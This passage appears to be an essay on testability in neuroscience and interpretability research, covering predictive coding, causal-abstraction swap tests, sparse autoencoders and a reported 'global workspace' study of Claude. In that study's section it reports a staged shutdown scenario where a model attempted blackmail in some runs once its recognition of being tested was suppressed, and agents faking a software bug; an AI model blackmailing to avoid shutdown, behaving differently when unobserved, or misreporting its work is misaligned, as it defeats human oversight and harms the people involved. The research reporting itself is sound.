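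There is little empirical progress so far. The experiment with the laser and the grey screen confirmed a risky prediction, but it doesn't favour the new model over the hierarchical variant, in which layer 5 was already the teaching signal. One reviewer also noticed that the model conflicts with the data. It implies that silencing layer 2/3 should have no immediate effect on layer 5, but stimulating layer 2/3 did have one. Perhaps artificial stimulation produces effects that normal activity doesn't, but this would need a test, and it would be an awkward defence of a model whose main evidence comes from artificial stimulation.

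The same reviewer pointed out that a 2025 model by Kevin Nejad and colleagues already had layer 2/3 predicting layer 5. In their simulations, layer 5's activity rose when they increased the output of cells with positive error signals and fell when they increased the output of cells with negative ones. Vasilevskaya and Keller later found effects in the same directions in mice. The reviewer wasn't sure how directly the simulation corresponds to the experiment. If the correspondence holds up, the earlier model deserves credit for the sort of successful advance prediction that Lakatos prized.

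For researchers who go on using predictive coding, the mouse result is an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and they can reasonably look for a missing type of cell before giving up the theory. Vasilevskaya and Keller rejected the old models and proposed a new one in the same paper, which fits Kuhn's view that scientists never do the first without the second. Their new model isn't ready to replace the old ones, however. They haven't built a working version, and existing JEPAs are hierarchical, while they think the cortex as a whole is not. They also haven't said what would stop the two networks from both producing the same useless output, such as a constant, which every JEPA needs some way to prevent.

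### When predictive coding imitates backpropagation

Predictive coding is also a theory of learning, and its main rival in that role is backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviews several ways brain circuits could approximate backpropagation using only the activity of the cells on either side of each synapse. The two theories overlap, because predictive coding can approximate backpropagation in this way under certain conditions.

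A chain of three units shows how. The input is 1, the first weight is $w_1 = 1$ and the second is $w_2 = 2$, so the middle unit's activity is 1 and the output is 2. The correct output is 2.5, so the error is 0.5. Backpropagation changes $w_2$ in proportion to the error times the middle unit's activity, $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. It changes $w_1$ in proportion to the error times $w_2$ times the input, $0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 1$. The first weight therefore changes twice as much as the second.

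In a predictive coding network, we instead fix the output at 2.5 and let the middle unit's activity $a$ settle where it minimises the total error,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - w_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi\,(2.5 - w_2 a)^2.$$

The first term is the difference between the middle unit's activity and the value predicted from the input, and the second is the output error weighted by its precision $\pi$. Each connection's weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the unit that sends the connection times the weighted error at the unit that receives it.

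| Method | Middle unit's activity | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.5000 | 2.00 |
| Predictive coding, $\pi = 1$ | 1.20 | 0.2000 | 0.1200 | 1.67 |
| Predictive coding, $\pi = 0.01$ | 1.01 | 0.0096 | 0.0049 | 1.98 |

The ratio between the changes approaches that of backpropagation as the precision at the output gets smaller. Their overall size isn't important, because a higher learning rate can make up for it. In larger networks too, if the correct answer hardly moves the network's activity from where the input alone would put it, predictive coding changes the weights almost exactly as backpropagation would.

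If two rules change the weights in the same way, they produce trained networks with the same behaviour and wiring, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by watching the network learn. In predictive coding, the middle unit's activity moves towards a better answer *before* any weight changes, from 1 to 1.2 in the first example, while in standard backpropagation it stays at 1. This shift shrinks as the two rules agree more closely. When they agree best, the activity moves only to 1.01, which an experimenter could easily miss.

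Error cells don't help much to distinguish predictive coding from backpropagation either. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites the mismatch responses in layer 2/3 as evidence that the cortex uses backpropagation, and supporters of predictive coding rely on the same responses. A lack of error cells in the cortex also wouldn't refute backpropagation. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* that the change in a neuron's activity over time can closely approximate the error that backpropagation would calculate. A neuron's activity just before an outcome could serve as the prediction, and its activity just after as the target.

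### Experiments on errors and targets

Another family of theories, target learning, holds that feedback pushes neurons towards a target activity, and synapses then change so that the neurons need less of a push next time. In *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) tried to test this against backpropagation. They used a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, the most common type of excitatory cell in the cortex, in which signals arriving at the far end of the cell's long upper branch, the apical dendrite, guide changes at synapses near its base. They checked the model with recordings from layer 5 cells in slices of mouse cortex. They then derived each theory's predictions for a whole population of cells and compared them with existing recordings from the visual cortex of living mice.

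The recordings matched target learning better than backpropagation. This is more informative than finding feedback or error signals in the brain, because the two theories made different predictions about the same data. However, the conference abstract doesn't give the size of the difference. The predictions also depend on the neuron model, so a version of backpropagation with a different kind of neuron might have done better.

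It is also unclear what the result means for predictive coding. An earlier abstract, *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024), lists predictive coding among the target-based methods. That makes sense when $\pi$ is 1 and the middle unit visibly moves towards a better activity, but with a small $\pi$ the same network approximates backpropagation. Evidence for target learning could therefore support one setting of predictive coding and count against another. The related preprint *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex* (2024) reports that its form of target learning can't easily be rewritten as backpropagation, so at least some target-based methods are real alternatives to it.

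*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* points out that target learning and methods like backpropagation both require a separate teaching signal for each neuron, rather than one general signal of success or failure. The targeted feedback that MIT reported therefore can't distinguish between them. The model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* combines features of both. Feedback from above gives each neuron a target, as experiments suggest it does in the hippocampus, and the dendrite then computes an error by subtracting local inhibition from that feedback. A recording from such a dendrite could therefore show evidence of both a target and an error.

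Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, asked what one would have to record to identify a learning rule. They trained many artificial networks with different rules, architectures, objectives, starting weights and rule settings. At intervals during training, they calculated summary statistics of connection strengths, unit activity and the immediate changes in each layer's activity, all of which a neuroscientist might hope to measure. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the rule from these statistics.

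Any one of the three was enough to separate different classes of learning rule. The classifiers also worked on architectures not used in their training, and when given data from only part of the learning process. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that the most promising measurement for real brains is the activity of several hundred neurons, recorded repeatedly and at wide intervals while an animal learns. Experimenters can already record from that many neurons, but measuring the strengths of thousands of synapses in a living animal is far harder.

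The result comes from simulated networks, where the true learning rule was always one of the options. A classifier trained on a few rules will pick one of them even if the brain uses a different one, just as the method for comparing circuit models favoured a wrong model when the true one was missing. Applying the approach to this dispute would require training the classifier on backpropagation, target learning, and predictive coding at a range of precisions. Its accuracy would probably be worst at low precision, where predictive coding and backpropagation change the weights in almost the same way.

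## Whether an explanation of a trained network can be refuted

Unlike neuroscientists, people who study artificial networks can read and change every weight and every activation (a unit's activity on a given input). Jonas and Kording had the same access to their microprocessor and still lacked a description of what it computed. Access alone therefore doesn't supply an explanation, but it should make a wrong one easier to detect.

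### Explanations that looked right

For years, interpretability researchers made little use of this advantage. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that the field relied on appealing pictures and stories about single neurons and too rarely stated hypotheses that an experiment could contradict.

Their main example of an appealing picture is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Most methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, we naturally conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

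In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-workers tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and also trained networks on shuffled labels. Many of the methods still produced nearly the same maps. An edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using any network, often produced very similar pictures. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they were right, and checking that a map looked sensible was a test with a severity close to zero.

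Experimenters have also tested the claim that saliency maps help people understand networks. In one study, seeing a network's saliency maps did not help people predict how it would answer questions about pictures. In a later study with new images, the maps helped only a little.

Explanations based on single neurons did little better when tested. A network trained to predict text had a famous "sentiment neuron" that responded to whether the text was positive or negative. When other researchers deleted it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well. Morcos and others deleted units from image classifiers and found that units with a strong preference for one class mattered no more than units with no clear preference. Another team deleted several units at once, and its results suggested that such preferences help slightly.

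Deleting a unit from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit. So in a separate study, Leavitt and Morcos penalised units' class preferences during training. The networks performed largely as well without these preferences, and some performed better.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating a specific causal hypothesis, measuring the result instead of inspecting pictures, comparing it with a baseline and, if an explanation is meant for people, checking that it helps them. They improve an example hypothesis in stages, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function", which is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" could turn out false, but finding some would reveal little about what they do. A better version predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects,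 in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely on combinations of units, which predicts that removing a direction in the activity would do more damage than removing single neurons.

Much of the field has since moved toward this approach. Researchers now routinely delete, add or exchange directions in a network's activity and measure what happens. But Leavitt and Morcos also endorse the standard that two networks with identical outputs should get identical saliency maps. This no longer fits what many researchers want, because an explanation of *how* a network gets its outputs should change when the mechanism does, even if the outputs don't.

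### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Suppose a network takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. A researcher claims that it first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$:

$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

Correct answers are no evidence for this order, because a rival network that starts with $y + z$ gives the same answers.

To get a better test, the researcher has to say where the network stores $S$, for example in a hidden unit $h$. The test then has four steps:

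1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 9), and record the activity of $h$.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set $h$ to the recorded value.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The source gives $S = 4 + 5 = 9$ and the base gives $z = 3$, so the output should be 12.

Different claims about $h$ predict different outputs:

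| What $h$ stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 |
| $y + z$ | 15 |
| $x$ alone | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Researchers call step 3 an interchange intervention. If the network and the algorithm agree after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree.

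Some swaps cannot distinguish $x + y$ from $y + z$. With the source (4, 5, 6), for example, both predict an output of 12. If the researcher draws all the digits at random, the two predictions coincide in 6.7% of swaps, so one swap has a severity of about 0.93 against this rival and two have a severity above 0.99. Repeating the test helps here, though it did not with the photographs of elephants, because the researcher can choose each pair of inputs independently.

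### What a mechanistic explanation has to match

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi looked for standards by which to compare explanations. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they define the kind of explanation that the field should seek. It has to be:

- *model-level*, so that it explains the network itself and not just its usefulness for some task such as medical diagnosis;
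- *ontic*, so that it refers to things that are really in the network and not merely to whatever gives people a feeling of understanding;
- *causal-mechanistic*, so that it traces how each step produces the next;
- *falsifiable*, so that tests could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. If $s_i$ is the state that the explanation predicts at layer $i$ and $x_i$ is the network's actual activity there, then

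$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i.$$

"First add $y$ and $z$" is behaviourally faithful to the network that starts with $x + y$, but not explanatorily faithful.

*Evaluating Explanations* draws on several philosophical traditions to choose between explanations that both fit the facts. These traditions favour explanations that are probable given the evidence, simple and fruitful, or derived from general laws. The paper takes from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, because changing any detail would stop it from accounting for the facts.

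Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole project depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. This conjecture is much harder to refute than a claim about one unit, because if nobody finds an understandable account of some network, an optimist can always say that nobody has looked hard enough. It works like the hard core of a research programme in Lakatos's sense, and researchers can reasonably judge it by how often the search for understandable accounts succeeds.

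### One network, several explanations

The swap test cannot always show which algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network keeps $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate units and adds them all in one step. A researcher who thinks it starts with $x + y$ can say that the first two units together store $S$. Swapping both from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, as that algorithm predicts. A colleague who thinks it starts with $y + z$ can swap the last two units and get $1 + 5 + 9 = 15$, as the rival algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass every possible swap, although the network adds neither pair first.

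Each explanation is suspect by Deutsch's criterion, because it would fit just as well with $y + z$ in place of $x + y$. If the network reduced $x$ and $y$ to their sum, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would produce the same activity where it stores $S$. In this network they don't, so an explanation that says the separate digits are gone by that stage is false.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how common this problem is. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Researchers usually either look for a circuit (a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole) and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for a place where the network carries it out.

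Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms could pass the swap test on the same network, and the same algorithm could pass it in different parts of the network's activity.

A made-up network for "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how circuits multiply. Units $a_1$ and $a_2$ both turn on if at least one input is true, and units $b_1$ and $b_2$ both turn on only if both inputs are. The network answers "true" when

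$$a_1 + a_2 - b_1 - b_2 > 0.5.$$

Of the 16 possible subsets of these four units, seven compute XOR by themselves, and four of those seven contain only two units. Someone who finds $a_1$ and $b_1$ and stops looking would have a circuit that reproduces every output and could believe it was *the* XOR circuit. Deleting units also gives confusing results. Removing $b_1$ alone breaks the network, because it then outputs "true" when both inputs are true, but removing $a_1$ and $b_1$ together leaves every output correct.

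Some claims about circuits are still testable. Deleting $a_1$ and $b_1$ is enough to refute the claim that the network needs that pair. The claim that a pair of units is enough to compute XOR is true of four pairs, and these four claims don't conflict. Some interpretations differ only in wording, so no experiment is needed to choose between them. For example, $a_1$ can be described as on for "at least one" or off for "neither".

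The harder cases are rival explanations that attribute different steps to the network but pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which should eliminate some of the rivals. It is uncertain how far their results carry over to large networks. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, so it offers few chances to catch a false explanation, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs. But a large network also has far more candidate circuits, and nobody can list them all.

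Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own internal steps. This is compatible with the small-network results, because there may be only one true sequence of steps even if the usual tests can't single it out. The difficulty is then to define when a step in an explanation matches a step in the network. Explanations are about sums or words, while a layer contains a long list of numbers, so somebody has to supply a translation between them.

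### When the translation does the work

A flexible enough translation can make the swap test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

The three-digit network, which has 1,000 possible inputs, shows how this can happen. Suppose each input produces a different pattern of activity in some layer, and the network always gets the sum right. The researcher can then list the pattern for each input in a table. To "swap $S$" from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3), the researcher looks up the pattern for (4, 5, 3) and puts it into the layer. The network outputs 12, as it would if given 4, 5 and 3 as input. With the same table, the network also passes the test for "first add $y$ and $z$", or for any other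 route to the correct sum. Success is certain whether or not the claim is true, so the severity is 0.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Random models can't do this. With a powerful enough translation, they still matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps, because the translation itself had learned the task.

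The obvious reply is to restrict the translation, and most researchers allow only linear ones, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to one or a few directions in the network's activity. A linear translation usually can't store a table of a thousand cases. But this restriction did not fix the test for the network that adds three digits at once, because the direction that weights $x$ and $y$ equally passes, and so does the direction that weights $y$ and $z$ equally.

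The restriction also needs justification, because it assumes that networks store the relevant variables as directions, which is itself a broad theory of how networks represent things. If a linear swap fails, either the algorithm is wrong or the network stores the variable in some other way. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, even though every number in the network is available. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of whether to keep the restriction a dilemma because, without it, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

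Controls are a more direct remedy. Adebayo's test on randomised weights applies to swaps as well as to saliency maps. If a method scores 95% on a trained network and 93% on a random one, the first score is almost no evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers can also run the method with an algorithm they know to be false, or fit the translation on some inputs and test it on others. Each control takes little more than another run of the program, and it measures how easily a false explanation passes, which philosophers can usually only estimate.

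### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published a large set of interventions inspired by a theory of the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) summarises the theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop from an idea by the psychologist Bernard Baars. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work without our awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all of them. We can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it, and the theory says this is all it means to be conscious of something.

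Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something in Claude that plays the role of a global workspace. They started from the idea that people can report what is in their workspace, so they searched for activity that a model is ready to put into words. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

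Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in its activity $h_\ell$ at position $t$ in a text would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They then averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

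The Jacobian lens combines $J_\ell$ with the weights that the model uses to choose its next token, which gives one direction in layer $\ell$ for each token. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The J-space component of a layer's activity is the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity.

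The theory implies that a model should reason with the same information that it can report. To test this, the researchers used prompts that require an unstated step. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and the "spider" direction is active in its middle layers although the word never appears. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

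The researchers checked whether the "ant" direction might just contain a bit of "6" by swapping the answers directly. Swapping answers worked only in later layers than swapping animals did, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

They also tested whether directions outside the J-space could do the same job. They built concept representations without using the lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

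| Test | Variation inside the J-space | Success with the J-space component | Success with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change which item the model says it thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Change an unspoken step in reasoning | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original value, the remainder's success fell to zero in the first test and 6% in the second, so most of its limited success had passed through the J-space. Leavitt and Morcos asked for this sort of comparison, which measures an effect and could have supported a rival explanation.

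Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that automatic tasks would not depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language. With "Spanish" changed to "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the same language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The swap applied only to the question, so the model might have picked up the language from the unaltered passage.

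An experiment on line lengths closes this gap. To continue a text with short lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains so that it can break the next one in the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model did this. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and changing those in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently represented the count throughout and moved it into the J-space only when it had to report or reason about it.

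The same method can test practical explanations of a model's behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did so in 180 runs. One explanation is that it recognised the scenario as a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then said it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore probably part of the reason, but not all of it, since the model still refused in more than nine out of ten runs.

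### Whether this tests the workspace theory

The J-space results could have turned out differently. The Jacobian lens finds directions that affect what a model will say, and those directions could have done nothing else. But the method also makes some of the results more likely. It selects directions by their average effect on later activity, so later layers would be expected to amplify them more than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues report amplification of up to about tenfold and take it as a sign of broadcasting. This is weaker evidence than the line-length experiment, in which directions that are good at changing the model's words did not affect an automatic task.

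The division between flexible and automatic tasks is also less well supported than those examples suggest. The researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position and gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks. Performance collapsed on two-step reasoning but barely changed on judging whether a text was positive, as the theory suggests. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally. But performance also held up on picking the odd one out, which people often do deliberately, and on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, though not on open trivia questions.

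Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space. This may be useful, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so anyone who adopts the definition can no longer test that claim.

In people, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing surge of activity. Dehaene and Naccache wrote that nobody had shown this in Claude, and proposed presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strengths to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly.

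The published work includes an experiment of this kind, with mixtures of two words instead of faint pictures. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the name of a country with a blend of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the model's input codes for the two countries. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers changed smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, it switched sharply.

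Ignition predicts this result, but so does the theory that networks commonly settle on one interpretation of an unclear input as they process it. The model's overall activity switched at the same depth, and the J-space developed its sharp transition only somewhat more quickly. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of networks as their input changed gradually. If networks commonly behave this way, the switch is poor evidence for a workspace in particular.

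Capacity is also a problem for the theory, because around 25 J-space directions are active at once, whereas Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. They suggested that many of the 25 might be facets of a single idea. Later analyses supported this suggestion. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words remained in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Lakatos would have counted this in the theory's favour, because an excuse for a mismatch led to a prediction that held up.

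Other mismatches have led only to excuses. In the theory, the brain's workspace consists of particular neurons with long connections and relies on recurrent loops, and Claude has neither. Dehaene and Naccache call the first difference largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously, and suggest that successive layers may serve the same function as loops. Both replies are reasonable, but they remove much of the theory's content about brains and leave a claim about functions, which recurrence no longer helps to test.

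It is also hard to see how any result from Claude could have counted against the theory as an account of the brain. If the researchers had found no workspace, neuroscientists would have said that transformers work differently from brains, so finding one is weak evidence for the theory at most. The results are much more direct evidence for a claim about language models, that what they can report is largely the same as what they reason with. The experiments tested that claim demandingly, and it mostly passed.

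The boldest prediction was that, if a model reasons with what it is ready to say, teaching it what to say when interrupted would also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty when asked to pause mid-task, then tested it without pauses. In situations where an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the model without this training at 0.25.

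A simpler explanation is that training on any ethical text makes a model more honest. Removing those directions might have the same effect if this were true, so the experiment doesn't rule it out. Training another copy on the same reflections, but attached to unrelated conversations, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. An independent replication guards against errors and peculiarities of Claude, but it doesn't make the workspace theory easier to refute. To do that, someone who hasn't seen the results could sort a new list of tasks into flexible and automatic ones, using only what psychologists know about people, before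 anyone tests how suppressing the J-space affects them.

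## The theory that networks store features as overlapping directions

The Jacobian lens and most swap tests rely on the theory that networks store features as directions. Researchers have tested this theory for long enough that we can ask how well it has done. Its modern history starts with word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. In 2013, researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 in 2025.

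### Two claims and the smallest case

Most interpretability researchers know the theory from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues. The theory combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and a stronger feature moves the activity further along its direction. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer can also store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once.

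If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, the layer's activity $x$ and the reading $r_j$ of feature $j$ are

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad r_j = v_j \cdot x.$$

A layer with two units can store two features in directions at right angles, so that neither feature affects the other's reading. A third direction has to overlap with at least one of them. The best arrangement spaces three directions of length 1 evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. A rectifier, the function $\max(0, r)$, then sets negative readings to zero.

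| Active features | Readings | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature exactly. If two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out and it recovers nothing. It therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, only one is active in 95% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, this falls to 43%.

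*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how to measure the crowding by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature vectors and dividing by the number of dimensions. Here that gives $3/2 = 1.5$ features per dimension.

Three features are an easy case because all the interference is negative, so the rectifier removes it. With five features in the plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, which the rectifier doesn't remove. The toy networks can also learn a constant to add before rectifying. A constant of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero but reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same tradeoff in general terms, with a nonlinear readout suppressing small, rare interference but also shrinking the real values.

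Larger layers have room for far more features, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the rest of the network can read them only linearly.

Elhage and co-workers showed that training produces such arrangements. When features were common, their toy networks stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. They could also do simple calculations, such as finding an absolute value, on features stored this way. These results establish that superposition happens in small networks built to show it, and make it plausible in large ones.

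### What the theory forbids

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the first claim. In the strong version, *all* the features a network uses are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the weak version, only *some* are, so a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version, often just to justify a linear method.

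Even the strong version can avoid refutation, because researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello, then used linear probes (simple linear readouts) to recover the board from its activity. Probes that classified discs as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "my discs" or "your discs" were right 99% of the time. This was a discovery about how the network represents the board. But if researchers may redefine a feature until a linear probe finds it, a failed probe never counts against the theory.

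To close this route, Lee and colleagues want every claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset in advance. If $x$ is the layer's activity on an input and $y$ the true value of the feature, then the layer represents the feature linearly if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(Wx + b,\; y)\big] \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the researcher has agreed to tolerate. Whether the network *uses* this information is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

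Such a claim is easy to refute, but it covers so little that thousands of them would not add up to a broad theory. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". A more promising middle course is to predict which features will be linear. Merullo and co-workers reported in 2025 that networks represent a relation linearly when its pairs often appear together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, and tend not to when the pairs are rare, as with companies and their chief executives. A few common relations without a linear form would count against this claim. Nobody yet knows whether frequency causes the difference.

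The superposition claim also has some testable consequences. The review of superposition cites a proof that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. *Toy Models of Superposition* offered preliminary evidence that overlap might contribute to adversarial examples. For example, if 100 inactive features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each by only 0.05 changes the target's reading by 0.5. Such a link would be the kind of new fact Lakatos wanted, but the evidence from toy networks doesn't yet confirm it.

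### Measuring features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a feature that someone thought to look for. To find the others, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which has a dictionary of many more directions than the layer has dimensions. It turns the activity $x$ into a list $h$ of how strongly each dictionary element is active, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b.$$

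The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ and $c$ are constants, and $\sigma$ sets most of the entries in $h$ to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active elements}),$$

or a close substitute, since the second term is awkward to optimise directly.

The three directions in a plane show why this might work. A dictionary with elements pointing left, right, up and down can rebuild any activity in the plane, but needs two elements for the second or third feature. A dictionary with the three true directions needs only one element at a time, so its penalty is smaller.

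The method has found many directions that people can interpret. The best known, in Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it shifted the model's answers towards the bridge. Other researchers have used probes to find directions for the latitude and longitude of places, the sentiment of film reviews and political leaning. This is good evidence for the weak version, which was already little in doubt. It is poor evidence for the strong version, because researchers chose the features and an early success of this kind generalised poorly. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in a standard test but fewer than 30% in a larger and more varied one.

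The theory also explains less of this evidence than it appears to. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical arguments that training should produce linear features apply only to a network's last layer. But experimenters usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and have found non-linear features most often in the last layer.

A sparse autoencoder may fail to find a feature because the feature is not a direction, or because the dictionary is too small, the penalty badly chosen or the training poor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A method that misses more than 90% of the features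 present will often fail whether or not the theory is true, so each failure is very weak evidence against the theory.

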